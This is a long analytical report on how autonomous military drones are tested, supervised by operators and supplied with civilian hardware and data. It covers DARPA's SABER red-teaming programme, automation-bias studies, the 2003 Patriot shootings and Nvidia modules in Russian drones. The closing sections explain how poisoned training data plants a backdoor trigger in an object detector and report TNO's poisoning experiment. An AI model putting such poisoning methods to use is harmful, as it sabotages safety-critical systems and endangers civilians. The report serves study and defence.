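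A red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, can prove that a weakness exists and show how much work it takes to exploit. If the team finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the system has no weaknesses, because a more skilled team, or the same team with another month, might have found one.

Learned systems depend on testing before deployment more than ordinary software does. In ordinary software, an engineer can read the line of code that arms a warhead two seconds after launch. But a learned system's category of "howitzer" is spread across a network's weights, so testers have to infer its limits from samples of the system's behaviour.

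### Why a high score on stored pictures is weak evidence

Developers often split one collection of pictures at random, train a detector on most of it and test on the rest. Both parts then share the same roads, seasons and cameras. A score of 99% shows that the detector works in those conditions, but it may not work as well in others. The success rate of Project Maven's models fell by more than half when they were moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

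A detector's average score can hide complete failure in one condition. If 100 of 10,000 test pictures show vehicles in snow and the detector gets all 100 wrong, it can still score 99%. Testing fifty versions on the same pictures and keeping the best one also inflates the score, because luck partly determines which version scores highest.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that test evidence supports a claim about a fielded system only to the extent that the version, conditions, sampled cases and measures match those of real use. The paper is about AI agents that help commanders, but its argument also applies to small detectors. Testing a detector on a fixed set of pictures may use the same version as the fielded system but match real use in little else, because the test leaves out the tracker, the guidance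 and the enemy.

### What a run without failures proves

Let p be the chance that the system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column below assumes half-hour live trials on one range operating eight hours a day.

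| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time on one range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2 days |
| 300 | 1% | 19 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The testers would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1%. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce ten errors a month in a large fleet whose drones assess 100,000 objects a month.

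Independent trials are hard to get. Three hundred frames from one approach amount to little more than one trial. Three hundred passes over the same ten trucks on the same afternoon are better, but if a truck's appearance decides the outcome, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials without a failure only put the failure rate below 26%.

The limit also holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose that the failure rate in those conditions really is 1%, that 5% of encounters in the field fall outside them, and that the system fails in 40% of those:

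overall failure rate = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

That is three times the figure from the test, and two-thirds of the failures come from one encounter in twenty. Running 30,000 trials in the old conditions would hardly help, because even if the failure rate there were 1 in 10,000, the overall rate would still be 2%. If just 15 of the original 300 trials had taken place in the missing conditions, the chance of seeing no failures among them would have been about 1 in 2,000. In an open environment, however, it is difficult to know which conditions the tests have missed.

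All of this arithmetic assumes that conditions arise by chance rather than being chosen by an opponent. Estimating the failure rate under attack requires having people attack the system in the field.

### SABER

In March 2025, DARPA set up a programme to test AI-enabled battlefield systems for security weaknesses. *SABER*, the agency's description of the programme, states that the operational security risks of these systems "remain largely unknown". Researchers had mostly tried attacks on such systems in simulation or controlled physical settings, and the Pentagon had little ability to check deployed systems for the same weaknesses. DARPA wrote this before it awarded the contracts. Russia has since put striped trucks on the road, but no measurement of their effect has been published, so the statement still fits the public evidence.

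Laboratory experiments may overstate what attacks can do in practice, because the attackers often had a copy of the model and full control of the image. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes such results as a large upper bound on what attacks can do, and calls it an open question whether attacks reach that bound in practice.

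This should not reassure the systems' owners either, because an untested weapon has not been shown to resist any attack. The upper bound also applies only to attacks carried out one at a time. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine them. An adversary who cut off the operator with a jammer and then misled the drone with a pattern might do more damage than with either attack alone.

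SABER has three groups of participants. Contractors build the attack tools, the developers of existing military systems lend them as targets, and a government team carries out the attacks. The targets are machines that could be in service within one to three years, and they run small recognition models, not large language models. DARPA planned two exercises:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
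| Task | Drive itself over rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission by itself |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, radar, and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) | Ordinary and thermal cameras |
| Attackers' aim | Lower its average speed | Lower its mission success rate |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |
| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

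The ground vehicle is probably from RACER, DARPA's recently completed off-road driving programme. A bidder called it RACER in a question in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and DARPA answered without correcting the name. Bastian (2025), in slides titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, also lists a vegetation index among the vehicle's sensors and describes the drone's thermal camera as optional. The slides show drones from the American company Skydio, but the exercise may not use one.

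Each exercise has four experiments over nine months, each lasting at least a week. The first uses existing attack tools to set a baseline, and the later ones use the contractors' new tools. According to the call for proposals, the attackers get no passwords, planted backdoors or model weights beforehand. DARPA later told bidders that it would also vary the attackers' access, from white-box to almost none. Comparing the results could show how much an opponent gains by capturing a drone and extracting its software.

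The red team may interfere with the scene, the sensors, the data links, the training data or the stored model. Taking over the steering directly doesn't count, because the tests are meant to find weaknesses that come from the AI. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model alone.

DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

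effectiveness = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between zero and one, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows the vehicle from 8 metres a second to 6, so that P is 0.75. With T and C both at 0.6, the score is 1.54. If the team then halves the time and the cost, the score rises to 2.22, a gain of 44%. DARPA's target for the last experiment is 40% above the baseline, so the team could meet it without slowing the vehicle further. A faster, cheaper attack is a real threat, but P is a better measure of the vehicle's vulnerability than the combined score.

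Average speed is also a poor measure of danger, because a vehicle loses speed when it brakes for an imaginary rock but not when it fails to see a soldier and drives on. In the drone's success rate, striking the wrong truck and getting lost in a field could both count as failures. DARPA may record such differences separately, and they matter more to civilians than the success rate does.

At least three companies have SABER contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a copy of an official award notice, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin, dated 1 February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract covering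 physical attacks such as printed patterns. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. Kitware also says it will develop protective techniques, although DARPA had told bidders that SABER would assess vulnerabilities and not build defences.

No results were public by early December 2026. If the 24 months began with the February awards, the ground exercise started around June 2026 and will end around February 2027, so three of its four experiments may already be over. The drone exercise would run until about November 2027. The findings may never be published in full, since much of the work is secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. A week on the range allows only about a hundred half-hour trials, too few to confirm a low failure rate, so SABER is better suited to finding weaknesses than to certifying that a machine has none.

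### Retesting after every update

Three hundred test flights without a failure are evidence about the version of the system that was tested. If developers then retrain the system, for example to recognise striped trucks, how far those results apply to the new version is a matter of judgement.

Retraining is getting faster. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that RACER can adapt a model to new terrain in about a day, while earlier vehicles often needed weeks. Testing now causes most of the delay in updating a model. If an update needed one day of training and 19 days of live trials, it would always arrive too late against an enemy that repainted its trucks every two weeks.

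Developers can save time by running the old and new versions on the same recorded footage and reviewing only the clips where they disagree. If the versions differ on 150 of 10,000 clips, reviewers can watch all 150 in a day and see whether the new version has started to flag school buses. This method misses mistakes both versions make and can't cover conditions nobody has filmed. Live trials can then concentrate on what has changed, such as new paint, and repeat a smaller number of old conditions as a check.

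Richard and colleagues propose that some test evidence should expire under specified conditions and that a named person should be responsible for what remains uncertain. Commanders would then have to keep revisiting the decision to field a system. For a drone, approval might lapse when a new camouflage pattern appears or when the fleet moves to another region. This only works if somebody has the staff and authority to withdraw approval from a weapon that units are already using.

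### The Pentagon's independent test office

In the United States, much of that job belongs to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run their own operational tests, and the office checks whether those tests are adequate and reports to Congress. When bidders asked DARPA who would take over SABER's methods, DARPA named this office first.

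In May 2025, two months after DARPA's call for proposals, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 30 civilian posts. In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed redundant functions for hindering the rapid deployment of weapons. The office had previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth estimated that the reorganization would save $300 million a year.

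GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, reports that the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of those removed had been cancelled or merged, so not all of the drop is lost scrutiny. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff told its auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. Breaking Defense mentions a gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

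Members of Congress quoted further GAO findings in a critical letter to Hegseth, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August. The testing office's staff went about two months without access to a central store of test data, because Hegseth had also ended the contract of the institute that managed it. By February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route that the Pentagon increasingly uses. GAO reported concerns that the services might be using that route to avoid operational testing.

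The office may have regained some staff. GAO's breakdown of posts by team adds up to 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, and the cyber team went from five back to nine. But the breakdown adds up to only 89 for May 2025, not 126, so the increase to 45 is not reliable evidence of a recovery. A law for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, and the letter's signatories say the Pentagon is not complying.

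The office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, and a month later *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had scrapped them. The services can still test their autonomous weapons thoroughly, but the public has lost one of the few independent accounts of whether they do.

### Fielding first or testing first

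Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former senior defence officials critical of the cuts said a smaller test office could get weapons to troops sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight. Delay also leads to deaths, because a robot that gets stuck on one ammunition run in ten may still be much safer than sending soldiers on foot. An army under attack can't wait five years for 30,000 trials without a failure.

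Combat also exposes a system to conditions that test ranges lack. In the earlier example, about 15 of the first 300 field encounters would fall outside the tested conditions, and the system would fail in about six of those. Within days, the developers would learn of failures that no number of trials in familiar conditions could have revealed. The six failures would cost $36,000 if each meant a missed howitzer and a lost $6,000 drone, but no army should be willing to learn this way if each meant a strike on a bus.

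One argument for fuller testing is that it saves money. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*, an opinion article, argues that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more money than the cuts to testing save, and will endanger the troops who use them. The financial argument is plausible for expensive equipment that stays in service for decades, but less so for a drone whose maker replaces the design every few months.

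A stronger argument is that combat reveals some errors more readily than others. Crews soon notice when their drones miss. They may never learn that a drone hit a farmer's tractor, because the strike destroyed the camera, jamming had cut the video, and the witnesses were on the enemy's side of the line. Developers who rely on combat reports will therefore correct missed targets faster than mistaken strikes, and may lower the system's threshold for attacking to do so. The reports also come only from places where the army is fighting.

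It makes sense to use combat data to improve how well a system finds howitzers, but to measure before deployment how often it mistakes tractors, buses and ambulances for targets. Some of this measurement can be done at the front while pilots still choose the targets. On a fibre-optic drone, whose video survives the strike, the software can record which object it would have attacked. Several hundred such flights, over different roads and in different weather, would provide an estimate of how often the software and the pilot disagree. Reviewers would still have to determine which was right each time, since the pilot can also mistake a tractor for a gun.

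## What a human supervisor can correct

Even a well-tested drone will make some mistakes that nobody has seen before. The obvious safeguard is a person who can overrule it. How many mistakes that person catches depends on what the screen shows, how many seconds are left to intervene and whether the radio link still works.

### Approving, stopping and setting limits

When a person has to approve each attack, an operator with a clear picture can reject a tractor that the software has labelled a howitzer. In strike videos from a Ukrainian corps, reported by the German newspaper Bild and relayed by OSINTukraine (2025), the interface draws green boxes around possible targets and purple ones around objects that the software has already recognised. A target turns red once the operator approves the attack. Paint that confuses the software may not fool the operator, because a truck with zebra stripes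 still looks like a truck. But if the software misses the truck and draws no box, the operator will find it only by watching the video itself.

Some errors happen after the operator approves a target. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes a Ukrainian interceptor drone that automates 95% of the engagement. The operator picks the target with one click, and the software recognises it again on the approach and guides the drone in. If the tracker switches to a nearby object during the approach, the drone hits an object the operator did not approve.

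A supervisor who is watching and can stop the attack can catch late errors like this one, or notice a family walking into the frame. The weapon goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes, so the stop command has to arrive before impact. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second, it is 25 seconds from impact at a distance of 500 metres, but a howitzer is still too small in the picture to identify. At 100 metres the supervisor might recognise it, but only five seconds remain.

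A supervisor who sets limits before launch doesn't need a radio link during the attack. The Decoder describes roughly this approach in software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, where an operator marks an area and authorises an attack, and the drones decide among themselves which one strikes and when. The operator can't correct an individual error, but can draw the area to keep the drones away from a village where errors would kill people.

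Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition may shift between these arrangements depending on the mission. Knowing the drone's model is therefore not enough to establish how closely anyone supervised a particular strike.

### One operator and twelve drones

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns five bombers to a single operator to save manpower, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that most so-called swarms use this arrangement of one operator with several machines, and that they have not been used in Ukraine on any meaningful scale.

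Suppose one operator oversees 12 drones, and each requests a decision every two minutes. The operator then receives six requests a minute and has ten seconds for each. Researchers call the largest number of drones one person can control the "fan-out". *FleetScape* (2026) explains that they estimate it from activity time, roughly how long a drone can work between interactions, and interaction time, how long each interaction takes. In the simplest version, 120 seconds divided by 10 gives 12 drones.

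In practice the operator has less than ten seconds, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each decision takes s seconds, the operator is busy for a fraction ρ = s ÷ 10 of the time. A standard formula from queueing theory then gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

wait = ρ × s ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

If each decision takes eight seconds, a request waits 16 seconds on average before the operator starts on it. The drone gets its answer after 24 seconds, and at 20 metres a second it has flown 480 metres by then. With five-second decisions the average wait drops to 2.5 seconds, and with ten-second decisions the backlog keeps growing. The operator therefore has to decide faster than the limit given by simple division, or the drones have to circle while they wait.

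What the operator sees matters even more. Suppose the drones send 120 requests in 20 minutes and half of them concern civilian trucks, about the same share as on the shared road in the earlier example. Fresh drones replace those that attack. An operator who sees the image rejects 80% of the civilian trucks, but also 10% of the military ones. These rates are invented:

| Situation | Military trucks attacked | Civilian trucks attacked | Share of attacked trucks that are military |
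|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, operator approves everything | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Label only, operator refuses half | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Image | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Image, but jamming cuts off four drones, which hold fire | 36 | 8 | 82% |
| Image, but jamming cuts off four drones, which attack anyway | 56 | 28 | 67% |

An operator who sees only "military truck, 0.94" cannot tell whether the label is correct. This can happen when the radio link is weak, because a label needs far less bandwidth than video and may get through when the picture doesn't. Refusing more requests to attack reduces the number of attacks but doesn't make them more accurate. Other information, such as a map of bus routes, could help, but there is little time to consult it.

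When jamming cuts off four of the drones, the result depends on what their designers programmed them to do when the operator can't answer. If the drones hold fire, the operator's accuracy doesn't change, but the army loses a third of its attacks on military trucks and the enemy learns that jamming can stop a drone from attacking. That is why armies want drones that can attack without a link. If the drones attack anyway, the fleet hits more than twice as many civilian trucks as it does when every link works. Most of those trucks are hit without a human check, even though the system nominally has an operator.

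The number of drones that a person can manage is not fixed. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 members of the public seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour. Changes of two or four drones between clips had little consistent effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when eight joined at once. This could matter if jamming stopped and eight drones reconnected together. The task tested only monitoring, but the researchers expect software to do most of that, leaving operators to assign tasks and handle new problems.

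People have supervised far larger groups in the field. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines DARPA exercises at US Army urban training sites. According to Oregon State University, the commander's estimated workload in the last exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. This does not show that a commander would notice one mistaken target among 120 requests.

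### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss something because the machine raised no alert. People can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. Results from experiments on decisions to attack vary widely, and much of the variation may come from whether participants could check the machine's answer.

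*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest effect. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or ally symbol for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance. They could not look at the symbol again, so they were in much the same position as an operator who sees only a label.

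*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested people on a task where they could check the answer themselves. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, which showed all the relevant features, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The trials counted include those in which the AI was right. The paper's statistical model estimates that when the AI was wrong, cadets changed about 8% of their answers to match it and civilians about 18%.

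Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. In untimed practice they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. With only two possible answers, the civilians were nearly guessing, so they had more reason to take advice. A difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the analysis could not isolate the effect of training.

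Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include every trial in which the AI was right and the participant kept their first answer, even if that answer was already correct. The 516 trials analysed for cadets are about as many as all their easier trials with AI advice, so the analysis can't have covered only trials in which they first disagreed with the AI.

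*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which AI labels made no significant difference. In it, 54 officer cadets watched clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to fire a remotely controlled gun. A second group of 27 watched darker, blurred versions. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first wrong one. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and participants had more time than the operator of 12 drones would.

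Soldiers may even trust a machine less than a colleague. According to its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians were at risk. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information removed the gap. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The experiments measured willingness to approve strikes, not the ability to spot a wrong recommendation.

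A more reliable machine can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more of this bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 500 correct requests may barely look at the next one. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. An army could also mix old images with known contents into the requests and count how many mistakes each operator catches.

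### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Tornado's transponder did not answer an electronic identification request. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, six times as long as the operator of 12 drones, but they saw only a symbol, with no picture of the aircraft. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

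US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had failed, without the aircrew's knowledge, but listed seven other contributory factors. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, when they should have covered only the known Iraqi threat. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the Patriot crew had not loaded one set of identification codes. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little training in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

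In the other shooting, a Patriot battery brought down a US Navy F-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification equipment, weak connections between air-defence systems and a largely automatic operating method that didn't suit the war. MIT Technology Review notes that radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the batteries to hold fire, but had little or no contact with them.

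The automatic method suited heavy missile attacks. The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as probable. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by better software, displays and training.

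### People make mistakes too

In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A human veto would not have helped, because it was the crew who made the error.

Unfamiliar objects can fool both people and software. Some of the Australian clips showed a person holding an oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing fell from 94% with a rifle to 32% with the camera, even in clear footage. A correct AI label did nothing to prevent this. Going by these figures, the cadets' main mistake was shooting at people with cameras, although the paper describes them as hesitant to shoot.

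People and software often make different mistakes, which is the best reason to combine them. An operator may not be fooled by a printed pattern that fools a detector, and a detector doesn't get tired after six hours, but a good decoy can deceive both.

### Limits on area, time, targets and number

A live supervisor can respond to something new, such as a bus that arrives after launch. Limits fixed in advance can't adjust to such changes, but they still apply when jamming cuts the link or the operator is overloaded. *GURU* (2026) describes a DARPA programme in which one commander supervised several aircraft, including in trials with communications offline. During an outage, the aircraft can follow only the instructions they already have.

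Suppose a search area of 20 square kilometres contains 40 civilian vehicles and the detector wrongly accepts 2% of them as targets, or 0.8 vehicles on average. Reducing the area to 5 square kilometres, with vehicles spread evenly, cuts that average to 0.2. If snow or deception raises the error rate to 20%, the averages become 8 for the larger area and 2 for the smaller one. A limit of one attack would then allow at most one mistaken strike, however badly the detector performed, but it would also stop the drones from attacking a second real howitzer.

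A limit on duration keeps the commander's information from going out of date. If two civilian vehicles enter the small area every ten minutes and none leaves, the original 10 become 22 within an hour.

A limit on target type is the weakest of the four when the classifier is wrong. A drone with orders to attack only howitzers will attack a tractor that it classifies as a howitzer. Narrower criteria can still help, as the British inquiry into the Tornado concluded. An area limit depends on navigation rather than on the classifier. False satellite signals could lead a drone over a village while its software places it inside the permitted zone, so the drone should hold fire whenever its position is in doubt.

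The Defense Science Board wanted both kinds of control for the Patriot, with more operator involvement and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A drone could also combine them. While its link works, an operator would approve each target from its image. If the link fails, the drone could make one attack within the next ten minutes, but only in an area that reconnaissance had just found empty of civilians. Otherwise it would hold fire. Near a town there may be no such area, in which case the drone would have to abandon the attack as soon as it lost its link.

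## Civilian data, models and parts in weapons: sabotage, spread and control

A drone that has to work without a radio link needs an onboard computer fast enough to run its detector in flight. In several Russian weapons that computer is a Jetson Orin, a small American module that students also use to build robots. Most of the other parts and much of the software also have civilian origins. Using civilian technology keeps autonomous drones cheap, but somebody may have tampered with the data or software before the army got them, and the army's enemies can buy or download the same parts, data and software.

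### What armies take from civilian robotics

Drone makers buy cameras from commercial suppliers. *War&Sanctions* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026) lists a Chinese Honpho camera from the Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian drone, among 35 electronic components that the agency's specialists identified in Russian weapons.

A drone's flight controller is a small board that reads its motion sensors and adjusts its motors many times a second. Hobbyists wrote much of the software for these boards and give it away. Righetti and Boulanin report in *Is Open Robotics Innovation a Threat to International Peace and Security?* (2025) that Ukrainian companies now widely use one such program, Betaflight, in attack drones. Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin studies autonomous weapons at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

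Larger robots often use ROS, the Robot Operating System, a free collection of tools that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. For example, the detector can send the location of a ditch to the route planner, which can then steer around it. Engineers developed ROS for civilian use, and a version called ROS-M now supports military robots.

The public models that developers adapt into military detectors have often been trained on everyday pictures, such as the 328,000 in Microsoft's MS COCO. That collection has categories for cars, trucks, buses and people, so a model trained on it can detect vehicles before it is trained on any images of tanks. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) say in *AutoDetect* that developing military detectors without borrowed models or public data takes an extremely long time and is sometimes impossible.

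### The processors in Russian drones

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone responsible chose its own final target. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Wrecked drones of the same type, called Molniya, had cameras and Jetson Orins but no antennas for contact with an operator. An operator apparently programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, where its software looks for something to hit, such as a propane tank.

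The missing antenna doesn't prove this by itself. The module also held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with the view below to stay on course. A drone that only navigated to a fixed point this way would also need a camera and a computer, but no antenna. The code is better evidence, because Ukrainian experts said it showed which kinds of target the software could recognise and attack. The V2U wrecks, which had no modem, also support the claim. Outsiders can't check all of this, though. The New York Times photographed the modules in two similar wrecks, but its article doesn't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people.

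The hardware is much less in doubt. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter, reports that Nvidia confirmed to the New York Times that the photographed modules were Jetson Orins. Jackson also searched Ukraine's public database of parts from Russian weapons and found nine Nvidia entries among 6,377, spread over seven kinds of weapon. The entries record types of part, so they don't show how many weapons contain Nvidia parts. Finding a module in a weapon also doesn't show what it does there. When Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in the new S-71 cruise missile in August, it said only that this "may indicate" the use of AI.

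Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, so the modules travel through other countries. Jackson cites a Reuters report, based on customs data, that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods of all kinds, including older Jetson modules, entered Russia through Hong Kong in the last five months of 2023. The V2U's module came inside a finished minicomputer from a Chinese company, Leetop. BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026) ("Nvidia minicomputer found in self-guiding Russian drones") reports that the module from the Zaporizhzhia attacks sat on a circuit board marked "Made in China". Nvidia replied that the Jetson Orin is a consumer product for students, developers and start-ups, and that it can't control resale. The claim about resale is plausible, since the company that designs a module may never deal with the one that sells the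 finished computer to a Russian buyer.

### How corrupted training data causes a later failure

Anyone who trains a model on public data risks data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data so that the model misbehaves. Poisoning happens before the model exists, unlike attacks such as the patterned umbrella and the striped trucks, which work on a finished model.

Suppose an opponent wants a detector to mistake any tank marked with a certain checked square for a civilian car. The opponent first gets altered pictures into a collection that developers download. Each one shows a tank with the square on it, labelled "civilian car". The other pictures in the collection are labelled correctly.

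The developers train their detector on the whole collection. For each picture, the penalty is −ln(the score the model gave the listed label). Suppose the model gives a tank raw numbers of 4 for tank, 1 for military truck and 0 for civilian car. Its scores are then 0.936 for tank and 0.017 for civilian car, so the penalty on an altered picture labelled "civilian car" is about 4.1. Only the square separates the altered pictures from the others, so training reduces this penalty by tying the square to "civilian car". Treating all tanks as cars would instead raise the penalty on the many correctly labelled pictures of tanks. If the square comes to add 8 to the raw number for civilian car, a tank carrying it gets 4, 1 and 8, and its civilian car score rises to 0.98. A tank without the square still scores 0.936 as a tank.

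The developers will probably notice nothing when they test the model, because it works normally on clean pictures. If they set aside part of the poisoned collection for testing, some test pictures will have the square and the same false label, so the model's mistakes will count as correct.

Months later, the opponent paints the square on its tanks, and the drones ignore them. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the square is its trigger. An attacker could also link a trigger to the label "military truck", which would make any bus carrying the trigger a target.

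Checking the labels would expose this attack, but not a clean-label attack, in which the labels stay correct and the attacker changes the pictures in ways people are unlikely to notice. Clean-label attacks have worked against classifiers, but Liezenga and colleagues found few poisoning attacks of any kind on detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them.

Ordinary software can contain backdoors too. Righetti and Boulanin recall that unknown people tried to insert one into XZ Utils, a program distributed with Linux. They also cite a survey in which most ROS users admitted they don't invest enough in their robots' cybersecurity.

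### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how well data poisoning works on images of military vehicles. No suitable public dataset existed, so they built one, MilCivVeh, from images available online. It contains 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three categories: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

They put a colourful square in the top left corner of 20% to 40% of the training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". They then trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, on the altered training set. The table shows the range of results for the newer version, YOLOv10, across nine sizes of square. The last column is the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses objects or labels them wrongly.

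| Training pictures poisoned | Attack success when the square was present | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The older version, YOLOv3, gave similar results, and its highest success rate was 52%. A good backdoor barely changes the model's performance on clean pictures, but this attack became effective only as the model became visibly bad. The poisoned models also labelled objects as military trucks in clean pictures, often as frequently as in pictures with the square. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the false labels probably caused most of the errors, and that the square contributed little. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that an opponent could plant a working trigger in a detector, though it is good evidence that bad labels ruin one.

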